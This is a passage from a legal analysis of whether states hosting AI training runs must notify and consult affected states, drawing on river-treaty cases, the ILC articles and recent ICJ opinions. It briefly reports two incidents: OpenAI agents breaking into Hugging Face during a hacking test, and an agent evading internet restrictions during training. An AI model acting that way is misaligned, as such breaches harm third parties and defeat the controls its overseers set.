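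The two decisions are compatible if joining a treaty with a consultation procedure counts as accepting a standstill. Uruguay had joined one, whereas the 1866 agreement on the Pyrenean waters contained no similar timetable. But the Court's main reason, that talks are pointless if the decision has already been made, would apply wherever a state has a duty to consult. Uruguay's concession about international law also supports a general standstill, although a concession by one party is weak evidence of custom. The most defensible view is that any state with a duty to consult must keep its decision open for a reasonable time, though custom does not set that time at 180 days.

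### Other time limits

The 1997 UN Watercourses Convention, a general treaty on shared rivers, has a timetable similar to the one for the River Uruguay. Article 13 gives a notified state six months to reply, and another six if it has special difficulty evaluating the plan. During this period Article 14 forbids the host to go ahead without the notified state's consent, which amounts to a temporary veto. Under Article 16 the host may proceed if it receives no reply, subject to its duties not to use the river inequitably or cause significant harm. If the notified state objects on those grounds, it must explain why, and Article 17 requires the two to consult. The host must then wait six more months, but only if the notified state requests this when it objects. The host could therefore have to wait a year in total, or eighteen months with the extension, unless the states agree otherwise.

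Article 19 of the Convention also lets a host start at once if the work is of the utmost urgency to protect public health, public safety or equally important interests, but the host must formally declare the urgency and consult afterwards if asked. A government racing a rival to build a powerful model would be tempted to invoke such a clause. If AI treaties copied it without defining urgency more narrowly, the standstill would probably fail in the cases where other states most wanted it.

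The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on prevention are looser. Article 8 forbids the host to decide on authorisation while it waits for a reply, for up to six months. When consultations follow, Article 9 only requires the states to agree at the start on a reasonable time frame for them. It does not expressly forbid the host to authorise the project during the consultations, though it refers to the host deciding on authorisation after they fail. Under Article 11, a state that hears of a project without being notified may ask for consultations, during which the host must, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period if asked. This provision would matter most for AI, because a foreign government might well learn about a training run only after it had started.

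### What the wait would cost a training run

The length of the tasks that AI models can complete is measured by how long a skilled person needs for them. Anthropic, an AI developer, reports in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that this length has been doubling roughly every four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gives a doubling time of 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), for tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time. The table below applies a four-month doubling time to the waiting periods.

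| Waiting period | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 Statute, CARU finds no risk | 30 days | 0.25 | 1.2 times |
| 1975 Statute, neighbour does not object | 210 days | 1.7 | 3.3 times |
| 1975 Statute, neighbour objects and talks fail | 390 days | 3.2 | 9 times |
| 2001 articles, reply only | 6 months | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 1997 Convention, objection and talks | 12 months | 3 | 8 times |
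| 1997 Convention, with extension | 18 months | 4.5 | 23 times |

These figures describe the whole field. A single company that had to wait could continue its research and start with a better design, so it would fall behind by less than the table suggests. The trend is also uncertain at the top end. METR, which developed the measure, warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its current tasks cannot reliably measure models with time horizons beyond about 16 hours. Danger also does not rise in proportion to how long a model can work.

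Even so, a wait this long would change the plan under discussion. Suppose a company plans a model that can handle tasks twice as long as the best existing model can, and its government notifies others on that basis. If developers elsewhere keep to the trend, the planned model would be about two doublings behind the best after 390 days. The company would no longer want to train it and would redesign the run, and the affected states could reasonably say that the new plan needed a new notice. A waiting period designed for pulp mills could therefore restart repeatedly without anyone acting in bad faith. To avoid this, the host could give notice of a range of planned runs up to a stated size, and consult again only when a company wanted to exceed it.

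How much the delay helps the affected state depends on what others do. Six months would let it repair vulnerable software, or at least the systems it most fears losing. But if a rival in a third country trained a similar model in the meantime, the affected state would face much the same danger, and the host's delay would have achieved very little.

The Pulp Mills dates suggest that a host could reduce the delay by consulting while other preparations are under way. Uruguay would have lost little time by consulting during its own licensing review. A training run usually has no such review, so the whole consultation period would be added to the schedule unless it overlapped with other preparations. Building a large data centre takes long enough for a consultation, but when construction starts, the company may not know which models it will train there.

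### What would have to wait

In Uruguay, the environment ministry issued a formal authorisation, so it was clear which decision the talks had to precede. Where a company needs no licence to train a model, the nearest equivalent is its executives' private decision to approve the computing budget. Public authorities issue permits for the data centre or its power supply, but these contain little information about the model.

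The International Court of Justice counted the port at Fray Bentos as part of the project because it was for the Botnia mill's exclusive use. It left out a terminal at Nueva Palmira, about 100 kilometres to the south, because other businesses used it too. By the same reasoning, a company could go on building a data centre that serves many customers and purposes. Pre-training would have to wait, because it produces the parameters of the disputed model and so resembles the mill's foundations. The small models that researchers train to plan a large one are harder to classify. They are closer to the studies behind an impact assessment, and forbidding them would leave the affected state with less information.

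Reinforcement learning would probably not need a separate notice if the original plan included it. The Court took this approach to the Botnia mill, where it considered drawing water from the river an integral part of putting the mill into operation. Governments could still agree to let pre-training go ahead and then pause training before reinforcement learning. They would then have a model to test, but its parameters would already exist.

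Whichever stage had to wait, a host state without legal power over training could only ask the company to delay it. In March 2006, after the talks had failed, Uruguay's president likewise asked both companies to suspend construction. ENCE stopped for 90 days and Botnia for ten.

AI companies have shown that they can stop too. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a test of their hacking ability. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning for two weeks. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run remained on hold, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted this run on 28 August. In September another agent evaded internet restrictions during training. The Press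 Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then paused all other tool-use training of its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

These pauses are good evidence that a developer can delay even a very large run and can interrupt training that has already begun. They are weaker evidence about a standstill under international law, because OpenAI chose when to stop and restart, in response to failures of its own systems. The August holds also appear to have lasted weeks rather than a year. A company might be much less willing to wait 180 days for a foreign government that had not yet found anything wrong.

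## What good faith requires

A host state could notify its neighbour on time, observe the whole waiting period and still have made up its mind before the first meeting. International law therefore requires states to consult in *good faith*, and tribunals use this standard to judge whether a state consulted in earnest or only in form. Because a tribunal cannot see what a government privately intended, it has to infer good faith from conduct, such as what the government disclosed, which proposals it examined and what it was prepared to change.

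### Rights and interests at Lake Lanoux

The Arbitral Tribunal in Lac Lanoux listed the main breaches of good faith in paragraph 11 of its award: breaking off talks without justification, abnormal delay, disregard of agreed procedures, and systematic refusal to consider the other side's proposals or interests. A state can refuse to sign any agreement without committing any of these breaches. It can also reject any particular proposal, because refusing to consider proposals is a breach only when the refusal is systematic.

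Paragraphs 21 to 24 are more demanding. France had argued that its scheme could not harm Spanish farmers, so the notice and safeguards in Article 11 of the 1866 Additional Act did not apply. The arbitrators did not let France decide that question. They called a state exposed to its neighbour's works "the sole judge of its interests" and held that it may insist on notification. By this reasoning, a government hosting a training run could not skip consultation just because its own experts considered the model safe.

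The host must then consider every interest that the project may affect, even one that does not correspond to a legal right. Taking note of complaints and protests is not enough. Under paragraph 22, the host must weigh these interests, try to satisfy them as far as its own interests allow, and show that it genuinely wants to reconcile them with its own.

The duty to show this matters if the dispute reaches a court. The arbitrators cited the Tacna-Arica award of 1925, in which US President Calvin Coolidge, arbitrating between Chile and Peru, required clear and convincing evidence of bad faith. An affected state therefore starts at a disadvantage. But a host with no evidence that it weighed its neighbour's interests would have trouble meeting paragraph 22.

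At a meeting in Madrid in 1955, the French delegation compared three schemes for the lake and preferred the first, while Spain would have accepted either of the others. Spain complained that France had imposed its plan unilaterally and had rejected alternatives that would have burdened France very little and helped Spanish farming a great deal. The tribunal replied that Spain was confusing *rights*, which a state can insist on, with *interests*, which the other state only has to take into account. The French scheme respected Spain's right to its water, and Spain had only an interest in a scheme designed around its agriculture.

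The host state may therefore initiate the project and design it without involving its neighbour. If the neighbour submits a design, the host must examine it but may prefer its own, as long as it takes reasonable account of the neighbour's interests.

The tribunal never examined whether the rejected schemes would have cost France as little as Spain claimed. It asked only whether France had protected Spanish interests well enough within the scheme France had chosen. On this approach, an affected state could press the host to remove data about dangerous viruses from a planned training run, or to guard the parameters better, but could not insist that the company train a different model. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles go somewhat further. Under Article 10, the two states should also consider whether the host could carry out the activity elsewhere or by other means, or replace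 it with a safer one. A host that followed Article 10 would at least have to explain why a less dangerous model would not serve its purposes.

The law is less clear about which interests count. Paragraph 22 covers interests "of whatsoever nature", which could include those of a foreign government that fears a new model will ruin its software industry. But the arbitrators were interpreting a border treaty and relied partly on the spirit of cooperation in the Pyrenean agreements. Under the Commission's Article 9, states consult about measures to prevent significant harm. Without a treaty, an affected state should expect to be heard about cyberattacks, but not necessarily about lost sales.

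Even if the talks collapse because the neighbour refuses to compromise, paragraph 24 requires the host to give the neighbour's interests a reasonable place in the final scheme. The arbitrators therefore judged the scheme itself as well as the meetings. France met the requirement because its position had changed a great deal since 1917, from paying compensation for lost water to returning all of it. The course of the talks, including which interests each side raised and what it was ready to give up to protect them, also helps to show whether the final scheme is reasonable.

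### Talks that can change something

The Lac Lanoux tribunal took part of its standard from an older railway dispute. After Polish forces seized Vilnius in 1920, Lithuania kept its border with Poland closed, which left part of a railway line between the two countries out of use. In 1927 the Council of the League of Nations recommended that they negotiate, and both governments accepted. Poland later claimed that Lithuania had to reopen the line.

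The question went to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. Its advisory opinion, *Railway Traffic between Lithuania and Poland* (1931), rejected the Polish claim. The judges held that a duty to negotiate obliges states to begin talks and pursue them as far as possible with a view to an agreement, but does not oblige them to reach one. The Spectator's *Equal Justice* (1931) noted that the decision was unanimous, so even the Polish judge had voted against Poland's interests.

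Pursuing talks "as far as possible" requires more than holding many meetings. Under the North Sea judgment of 1969, a state may not insist on its own position without contemplating any change to it. Denmark and the Netherlands had wanted a seabed boundary at equal distance from each country's coast. West Germany's coast curves inwards, so this method would have given it a small share. The Danes and the Dutch believed the law required the method and saw no reason to depart from it in the talks of 1965 and 1966. The Court found that the method did not bind West Germany and that these talks had not been meaningful. The three countries negotiated again, and treaties signed in 1971 gave West Germany a larger area.

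Denmark and the Netherlands had been sincere, and the Court did not accuse them of lying or stalling, but their view of the law left them nothing to discuss. A state that hosts AI training could easily make the same mistake. Its lawyers might be convinced that no other country can veto a training run. If its diplomats then answered every request by repeating this, the state would have failed to consult, even if its lawyers were right.

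### The Chagos marine reserve

The United Kingdom's dealings with Mauritius over the Chagos Archipelago, a group of islands in the Indian Ocean, are a good example of failed consultation. The United Kingdom separated the islands from Mauritius in 1965, before Mauritian independence, and promised that fishing rights there would remain available to Mauritius as far as practicable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Chagos Marine Protected Area Arbitration* (2015) records that on 1 April 2010 the United Kingdom established a protected area around the islands, where commercial fishing was to end.

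Mauritius had learned of the plan from a newspaper in early 2009. The two governments met once to discuss it, in July, and in November Britain opened a public consultation that Mauritius had not agreed to. Mauritius refused to continue the bilateral talks while that consultation was open. Britain then announced the reserve without another meeting.

The arbitrators held that Britain had breached the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which obliged it to have due regard to Mauritius's rights. They thought this duty would usually involve at least some consultation with the state that holds the rights. In their view, neither government had really engaged with the other in July 2009. But Britain had led Mauritius to expect more talks, and gave no convincing explanation for its hurry. It had also assumed that the reserve would be good for Mauritius without confirming this with Mauritius.

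The tribunal also compared Britain's treatment of Mauritius with its treatment of the United States, which has a military base on Diego Garcia, the largest island. British officials had weighed the interests on both sides, suggested compromises and offered assurances when dealing with the Americans. The comparison is persuasive because the same government was working on the same project. If a state that hosts AI training gave its closest allies a detailed briefing and months to comment on a planned model, it could hardly claim that a two-page notice was the best it could do for everyone else. It would have to explain the difference in treatment, though it might have good security reasons for it.

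The Chagos award applies most directly where the affected state has a right at stake, as Mauritius did. The no-harm rule gives other states a right to expect the host state to take diligent steps to prevent significant harm, so they could rely on the award in a complaint about a dangerous model. They could rely on it much less easily to protect a commercial interest.

### A long dialogue does not create a duty

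Bolivia lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, and for more than a century the two countries talked on and off about restoring its access to the sea. Bolivia eventually asked the International Court of Justice to hold that Chile was obliged to negotiate. Its main claim, according to the law firm Fietta, was that Chile had created this obligation through agreements, declarations and other acts. In *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018), the court rejected every ground Bolivia raised. The vote was 12 to 3, according to MercoPress' *Chile cannot be forced to negotiate a Bolivian sovereign access* (2018).

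The Court began from the principle that states are free to start and end negotiations. A state can bind itself to negotiate, but only if its words and conduct show an intention to be legally bound. It must then negotiate in good faith. Decades of friendly statements did not show that intention. The Court also refused to recognise a general rule that one state's legitimate expectations can create an obligation for another.

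This is consistent with the Chagos award, where Mauritius's expectation of further talks counted against Britain. Britain already had a duty to consult under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, and the expectation helped to show how it should have carried out that duty. Bolivia, by contrast, argued that an expectation could itself create a duty.

Under the 2018 judgment, therefore, a host state that briefs foreign governments on its companies' AI plans for several years does not commit itself to continuing. This gives host states less reason to fear offering such briefings. A foreign government that wants to be certain of a hearing needs a treaty or must show that customary law already requires consultation.

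### The affected state's own duties

The affected state must also act in good faith, and either side can commit the breaches described in paragraph 11 of the Lac Lanoux award. The affected state could do so by cancelling meetings until a company missed its slot on a shared cluster of chips, or by raising a new complaint each time the host answered the last one.

The International Law Commission also gives an affected state some duties that it could find inconvenient. Under Article 11, a state that wants to be notified of an activity must supply a documented explanation of its grounds, and the Commission will not accept "vague and unsubstantiated apprehension". If the host still thinks it has no duty to notify, it must document its own reasons. Article 12 applies while the activity is under way. A foreign government that knew of an attempt to steal the parameters, for example, should warn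 the host rather than save the information for a lawsuit.

The standards that the affected state applies at home are also relevant under Article 10. Suppose a government lets its own companies train comparable models without outside testing but demands six months of outside testing for a foreign one. It could still have a valid safety concern, but the host would have good reason to doubt that the demand was only about safety.

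An affected state that objects to everything is harder to judge. On 5 March 1956, the head of the Spanish delegation rejected France's latest offers because Spain found any diversion of the lake unacceptable, and said that discussing the amount of water was quite useless. The tribunal did not say that Spain had acted in bad faith. Spain had held the same legal position throughout and believed in it. Yet by the 1969 standard Spain negotiated poorly, because it would not contemplate any scheme that diverted the water.

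The sensible test is whether the objections give the host something to answer. A government that sends forty objections to a training run, each with technical reasons and a proposed change, is consulting properly even if it is exhausting to deal with. If a government demands cancellation and refuses to discuss safeguards, the host must still give its interests a reasonable place, but the government has wasted its best chance to influence the safeguards. When the Commission explains why the host may go ahead after failed consultations, it mentions the danger that an affected state will paralyse genuine efforts to negotiate.

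### Signed contracts and full explanations

If a host state has already signed contracts for a project when it consults its neighbour, its good faith depends on whether those contracts still allow the changes the neighbour is likely to request. Such consultation is often in bad faith, however patiently the host listens. But the Lac Lanoux award gives the host the initiative, and no government can present a serious plan without some preparation, so the contracts alone do not prove bad faith.

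A company that has bought chips for general use can still change the data, safeguards or size of a training run. But if it has promised to deliver a model that can find and exploit software flaws to a ministry by 1 March, with heavy penalties for delay, a consultation in February about that ability is almost worthless. The contract could avoid this problem by letting the company change or postpone the work after the consultation. An authorisation is different, because the standstill forbids the host to grant one during the talks.

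A host state can lawfully proceed with its original plan unchanged after answering each objection in detail, with figures. It has to contemplate changes, but it may decide that they are unnecessary or too expensive. The original plan may already protect the neighbour, especially if the host knew the neighbour's concerns in advance. If consultation always required a concession, hosts would add bad features to their plans in order to remove them later.

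The host's reasons must also be good. Under paragraph 22, the host must satisfy the neighbour's interests as far as its own interests allow, so it should not refuse an easy and effective safeguard merely because it dislikes being told what to do. Suppose a foreign government asks for two weeks' warning before a company releases a model with strong hacking abilities, so that its hospitals can install security updates. If the company had already planned a month of final tests, a refusal would be very hard to defend. If waiting two weeks would let a rival release its model first, the host would have a reason to refuse, though the affected state could fairly doubt that it was good enough.

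A tribunal would find a breach much more easily in the case of the contracts than in a fully reasoned refusal, because it could compare dates. To condemn the refusal, it would have to decide whether a safeguard's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The Lac Lanoux tribunal called this kind of judgment delicate, and said it would rely on the negotiations without substituting itself for the parties. A tribunal is therefore likely to find bad faith when a host decides too early or refuses to engage, but less likely to find it when a host engages fully and then gives its own interests too much weight.

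### What to disclose about a training run

Other governments should receive notice of a training run after the company has proposed the run's size, data and budget, but before its executives commit the chips. The host government would then have to send something specific enough to discuss. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen AI companies promised to assess the risks of their most capable models before and during training, and to share details they could not publish with trusted actors, such as their home governments. In *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, Belfield (2025) proposes a useful list of eight kinds of information that companies could share before a run begins.

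Belfield had the public and home governments in mind. A foreign government needs much of the same information, but the host has more reason to be careful about sharing it. The table adapts Belfield's list to foreign governments and includes suggestions for what the host could withhold.

| Subject | What to tell affected states | What the host could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Expected start and end of training, and the date by which comments must arrive | Exact release plans |
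| Scale | Approximate total computation, compared with earlier runs | Costs and the design of the computing system |
| Data | Whether the data include dangerous material, such as biological sequences | The datasets and their suppliers |
| Forecast capabilities | Expected level in each dangerous field, with the margin of error | Training methods and details that would help an attacker |
| Risk assessment | Who could suffer harm, how, and how badly | Specific weaknesses that nobody has yet repaired |
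| Security | The standard of protection against theft and sabotage | The layout of the defences |
| Location | The country and the company responsible | The exact site, if disclosure would increase the danger |
| Testing | Who will test the model, with what access and for how long | The test questions |
| Conditions for stopping | Which results would pause the run, and who decides | Very little |

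Belfield argues that disclosure would not burden companies much, because they already have all this information when they plan a training run. That seems right, and it weakens the excuse that a plan is not yet ready to share.

Belfield also argues that the length of a training run, its total computation, the amount of data and the expected abilities should roughly fit together, so a reader can check each against the others. This is especially useful to foreign governments, which cannot inspect the company themselves. If a notice described a run ten times larger than the company's last one but predicted hardly any new abilities, an affected state could ask why. The check is imperfect, because companies can also improve a model through better methods or long reinforcement learning, and a reader who saw only the total computation could miss such improvements.

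The conditions for stopping may matter more than the forecast. Belfield stresses that training can produce surprises and that companies should monitor for them. A host that says "the model will be safe" asks other states to trust its prediction. It would do better to say that the company will pause if the model breaks into a well-defended test network without human help, and that the host will inform other governments within three days. This commitment is useful even if the forecast is wrong, and other states can object that the threshold is too high.

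The first notice also needs updates. Article 12 of the International Law Commission's articles requires the states to exchange relevant information in good time while the activity is under way, and sometimes after it ends. The Commission's example is nuclear waste, which remains dangerous after the plant has closed. A model can also remain dangerous after training stops, because a thief can still copy its stored parameters. The Commission sets no schedule for these updates. A test result that shows an unexpected ability should be reported promptly, but an uneventful week of training need not be.

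### What the host may keep secret

Article 14 of the same articles allows the host to withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. This exception would cover a model's parameters, its training algorithms and the details of its security. The host also has a simpler reason to withhold the parameters, since sharing them to warn other states about a dangerous model would give those states the model itself.

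The Commission calls the exception narrow. A host that relies on it must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as the circumstances allow, which can include a general description of the risk and the type and extent of possible harm. The host could therefore refuse to explain how a model learned to attack industrial control systems, but it should tell a foreign government that power stations are at risk and which kinds of equipment to protect.

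Belfield makes a similar distinction for security measures. Companies could publicly confirm that their protection is good enough and reserve the full details for trusted actors. Foreign governments would often have to accept something close to the public version, because some may want to steal the model. Secrecy about location is harder to justify for the largest sites. Belfield points out that a cluster using a gigawatt of power is economical mainly for the biggest training runs, and that satellite images can show its power supply.

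If objections must be documented, the host could withhold the evidence about a model and then unfairly dismiss a foreign government's concern as unsubstantiated. Good faith should prevent this. The more the host withholds, the less proof it can reasonably demand, and the more it should help the affected state get answers in other ways. It could let that state submit questions for the host's own testers to put to the model, or agree on an outside laboratory that both governments trust to read the full assessment and report only its conclusions.

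Rival governments would still find this uncomfortable, because even a notice without technical secrets would show a rival roughly how far a company had got and when it expected to finish. Article 14 may also protect some of this information, since release dates and costs can be industrial secrets. But a host that classified the size and timing of a training run and the model's forecast abilities would have almost nothing left to consult about. If it cannot reveal them to a particular government, it should say so and offer what remains, such as a description of the possible harm and the conditions for stopping the run.

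### Answering objections and keeping a record

The host should answer each objection in writing and say whether it accepts the proposed change in full, in part or not at all, and why. A rejection should address the effect on the affected state as well as the burden on the host. For example, if a foreign government asks for stronger protection against theft, the host might reply that it will add a second approval for every copy of the parameters, but will not disconnect the cluster from the internet because this would delay training by five months. That reply gives the other government something to dispute, unlike a general assurance that the host's security is excellent.

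Good faith also requires that objections reach people who can change the project. At Lake Lanoux, the French government both conducted the talks and controlled the concession. If objections to a training run never reach the company's executives, the host state has consulted only in form. To consult in good faith, it would need to send the objections to the company before the final decision, require a reasoned reply, and have the power to impose a change if the reply was inadequate.

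To make this sequence easy to check, the host should keep the plan as it stood on the day of the notice, every message it sent and received, minutes approved by both sides, the alternatives it examined and their estimated costs, and a list of the changes it made. It should also record when the company approved its budget and signed its main contracts, which would show whether the plan was still open to change. Secret material can go in a separate file, with a note of what the host withheld and why.

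Such a record protects a host that has behaved well. The Lac Lanoux arbitrators quoted the minutes of the meeting at which Spain turned down the last French offers, and they traced France's concessions through nearly forty years of correspondence. In the Chagos case, the British government's own papers hurt its case because they showed that it had dealt much more carefully with the Americans. An AI company will have plenty of internal messages about why it chose a plan and how seriously it took the objections. If these contradict its official answers, those answers will be weak evidence of good faith.

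## Whether states that host AI training owe this duty

The Lac Lanoux and Pulp Mills decisions both applied treaties on shared rivers, but no treaty obliges a state to consult others about a training run. An affected state would therefore have to rely on customary international law. It could now show fairly easily that custom imposes a duty to consult about environmental harm, but it would be much harder to show that this duty covers AI.

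Showing that the duty is customary is worth the effort, because a host state cannot avoid a customary duty by staying out of a treaty. In *Stringent due diligence under customary international law*, Foster gives the example of the United States, which will still have to follow the customary rules on climate change after it leaves the Paris Agreement.

### From river treaties to custom

In 2015 the International Court of Justice decided two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, whose border partly follows the San Juan River. Costa Rica complained about Nicaraguan dredging, and Nicaragua about a road that Costa Rica had built, mostly close to the river. In paragraph 104 the Court set out what a state must do before it starts a project. It must find out whether the project could cause significant harm across the border and, if so, carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the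 assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the affected state in good faith, where this is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm. The Court derived these steps from due diligence, so they do not depend on a river treaty.

The Court did not apply the last step, however. It found that the dredging carried no significant risk, so Nicaragua did not have to notify Costa Rica. Costa Rica had broken the law by building the road without an assessment, and the Court decided in paragraph 168 that it therefore did not need to consider whether Costa Rica should also have consulted Nicaragua. This reasoning would benefit a government that never assesses training runs, because a court could fault it for the missing assessment without deciding whether it should also have consulted other states.

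The American judge Joan Donoghue agreed that states owe their neighbours diligence but doubted that customary law contained rules as specific as these. Her doubt had some force, because the Court relied on its own judgment in Pulp Mills and did not survey what states do. She still thought procedure mattered, and Brunnée, in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change*, counts her among the judges who criticised the Court for separating procedure from the duty to prevent harm.

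The Court confirmed the duty in 2022 in a case about the Silala, a small river that flows from Bolivia into Chile. Neither country had joined the UN Watercourses Convention, so custom governed the dispute. Chile complained that Bolivia had not notified it of several works, including a fish farm and some small houses. The Court held that custom requires states sharing a river to notify and consult each other about any planned activity that carries a risk of significant harm. Article 11 of the Convention goes further and requires states to exchange information about all planned works, but the Court found no evidence that this duty is part of custom. Chile's complaint failed because it had not shown, or even alleged, that the works could cause it significant harm. If states that share a river need not tell each other about harmless projects, a foreign government can hardly claim a customary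 right to general briefings on AI plans without first pointing to a serious risk.

Both cases concerned neighbours on a river. In *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), an advisory opinion for the UN General Assembly, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent harm also covers the global climate. It rejected some governments' argument that the duty covers only damage that passes directly from one country into another, and so excludes climate change, which results from emissions everywhere.

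The Court was more cautious about consultation. In paragraph 299 it held that diligence "sometimes" requires a state to notify and consult others, but only when the planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and consultation is necessary to determine how to prevent it. Foster notes that lawyers have treated notification and consultation both as a separate customary duty and as part of due diligence. A host state would prefer the second view, because it could then argue that its other precautions were good enough. The Court made that argument difficult by repeating that states can be answerable for their procedural duties separately.

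An affected state also need not wait for damage before alleging a breach. Brunnée explains that, under Pulp Mills and the 2015 judgment, a state seemed to breach its duty to prevent harm only if harm occurred. The Court has now made clear that a state can breach the duty by failing to act on a risk, although a state claiming compensation must still prove that the failure caused harm.

Advisory opinions are not binding, but the judges adopted the operative part of this one unanimously. A government would now find it hard to deny that customary law can require consultation about a serious environmental risk. To extend the duty to AI training, an affected state would also have to show that the rule applies beyond the environment, that damage done through software counts, that training creates the risk, and that the risk is foreseeable enough.

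### Beyond the environment

The International Court of Justice derived the environmental duty to prevent harm from a general principle in its Corfu Channel judgment, which concerned Albania's failure to warn ships about mines rather than pollution. Most participants in the climate proceedings relied partly on that principle to argue that the duty covers the climate. It would be odd if a host state had to consult its neighbour about fumes that damage crops but not about software that could shut down hospitals.

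The host could reasonably reply that Albania, in Corfu Channel, had to warn of a danger it knew about but had no plan to discuss. The Court developed the duties to assess, notify and consult in cases about rivers and the environment, and in 2025 it again described them as ways of preventing environmental harm. The host could therefore accept Corfu Channel in full, promise to warn other countries of any attack it learned about, and still deny that it had to consult them before a training run.

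*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that states must regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which scientific uncertainty does not excuse a state for failing to act against serious or irreversible harm. In support, it cites agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety that include precaution, and the Stockholm Declaration of 1972, which linked the environment to the right to life. It also acknowledges that the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst confines the principle to the environment, and that in 1998 the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body considered its status outside environmental law unsettled.

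Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, precaution does not by itself create a duty to consult, because it concerns how a state should act when the evidence is incomplete. Foster sees due diligence becoming a standard that courts read widely into international law, but a standard of care does not create a duty to consult either, because it applies only where a duty already exists.

The affected state's lawyers should probably start by complaining about environmental damage, which could avoid much of this difficulty. A model that could help an attacker open the valves of a chemical plant, or design a disease that spreads among wild animals, threatens the environment in the ordinary sense. This argument would not help a state that feared only harm to its banks.

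### Damage done through software

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles protect people and property as well as the environment, but Article 1 limits them to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The Commission wanted to exclude the effects of monetary, social and economic policy. The limit also clearly excludes the loss of jobs or exports that a government fears a foreign model will cause.

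A cyberattack that bursts a pipeline is harder to classify, because the damage is physical but the attacker causes it with code. According to the Commission's commentary, the activity must itself have a physical quality, and the harm must flow from that quality. In the commentary's example of a weapons stockpile, the risk that the explosives will blow up in storage counts, but the risk that an army will fire the weapons does not, because storing weapons does not in itself lead to their use in war.

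A data centre has physical qualities, such as the heat it gives off and the water it consumes, but these have nothing to do with hacking. On a strict reading, the articles therefore do not cover a model's ability to attack computers. A more generous reading would require only that the final damage be physical, but the strict reading fits the commentary better.

The articles are not in themselves customary law, however, and the Commission adopted the limit mainly to keep its topic manageable. The International Court of Justice did not rely on any such limit in 2015, 2022 or 2025. An affected state could therefore cite the Court's decisions instead, but those concern rivers and the environment, whereas the articles cover harm to people and property generally. The state cannot simply combine the articles' broader coverage with the absence of a limit in the Court's decisions.

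Governments disagree about whether they owe each other diligence in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts recommended that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful acts with digital technology, and called this a voluntary norm. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have since described it as a legal duty. Israel, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have doubted that customary international law contains such a rule for cyberspace. Sayapin, in *International Law for a Fragile World*, calls state practice in this field uneven and thinks strategic ambiguity shapes it as much as legal conviction does.

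Even the governments that accept the duty mostly have in mind attacks they know about. On this view, a state might have to shut down a server being used to attack a foreign hospital, but it would not have to consult anyone before a company builds a tool that could be used in such an attack.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, an article from the non-profit Partnership on AI, comes closer to what an affected state needs. It argues that international law "arguably" obliges states to take care when they allow companies to develop AI agents on their territory or to deploy them. The duty would protect people and companies abroad as well as foreign governments, whether an agent malfunctions or someone misuses it. But the evidence supports little more than "arguably", because governments disagree even about the simpler case of a known cyberattack.

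### Training as the source of the risk

Training gives a model its abilities and many of its faults, which weakens the argument a host might make that training harms nobody and that other countries should complain about whoever later uses the model. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, explains that companies in many industries build products on the same base model, so an error in that model can spread to all of them, in several countries at once. Tran is writing about compensating victims, but the point also favours early consultation, because a fault is much harder to correct once thousands of products depend on the model.

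Oil is a useful comparison because it does most of its damage to the climate when a customer burns it, perhaps in another country. In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice nevertheless held that the assessment of an individual project may have to cover its downstream effects. Foster reports that Judges Bhandari and Cleveland took this to mean that a government must consider the burning of fossil fuels when it licenses or subsidises their production, since companies produce them to be burned.

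Companies likewise train models so that people will use them. But oil is normally burned, whereas few customers buy a model to commit crimes such as attacking a power station, so the comparison fits harm from a model's ordinary use well and crime less well. The host state can also cite the Lac Lanoux tribunal on deliberate misuse by a government, since the tribunal knew of no general rule against a state acquiring the means to injure its neighbour.

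The affected state's argument is strongest when a model causes trouble during training. In September 2026, an OpenAI agent evaded internet restrictions during a training run. No customer or criminal was involved, so the danger arose from the training itself, as it does from storage when stored explosives blow up. Evading a restriction falls far short of significant harm, but the incident makes it difficult to argue that training is only preparation for a later, riskier activity.

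Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, warns that it may be impossible to link a harmful AI system to any particular jurisdiction. This problem is serious once copies are in circulation but less so during training, because data centres have a physical location. But a company in one country may train a model on chips in another. Both countries could then be host states, since the duty covers activities under a state's jurisdiction as well as those on its territory. Each might leave the consulting to the other.

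### How much foresight the law requires

A state may have to act before it is certain of a risk. The International Court of Justice agreed with the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea that a state lacks diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks".

Some critics would deny that AI meets even this test. Druzin and colleagues quote the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that dismissed the dangers behind a Californian safety bill as "speculative fiction", and discuss John McGinnis, a legal scholar who would postpone regulation of existential risk until regulators know more. They accept that scientists disagree about whether that risk exists, but cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey is good evidence that the concern is respectable,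 though weak evidence about the danger of any particular training run.

An affected state can base its case on a danger that is smaller and better documented than extinction, such as break-ins by AI agents. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. After that incident, a host state could not seriously dismiss as fiction the risk that a similar or stronger model would do the same, although it could still dispute how much damage would follow.

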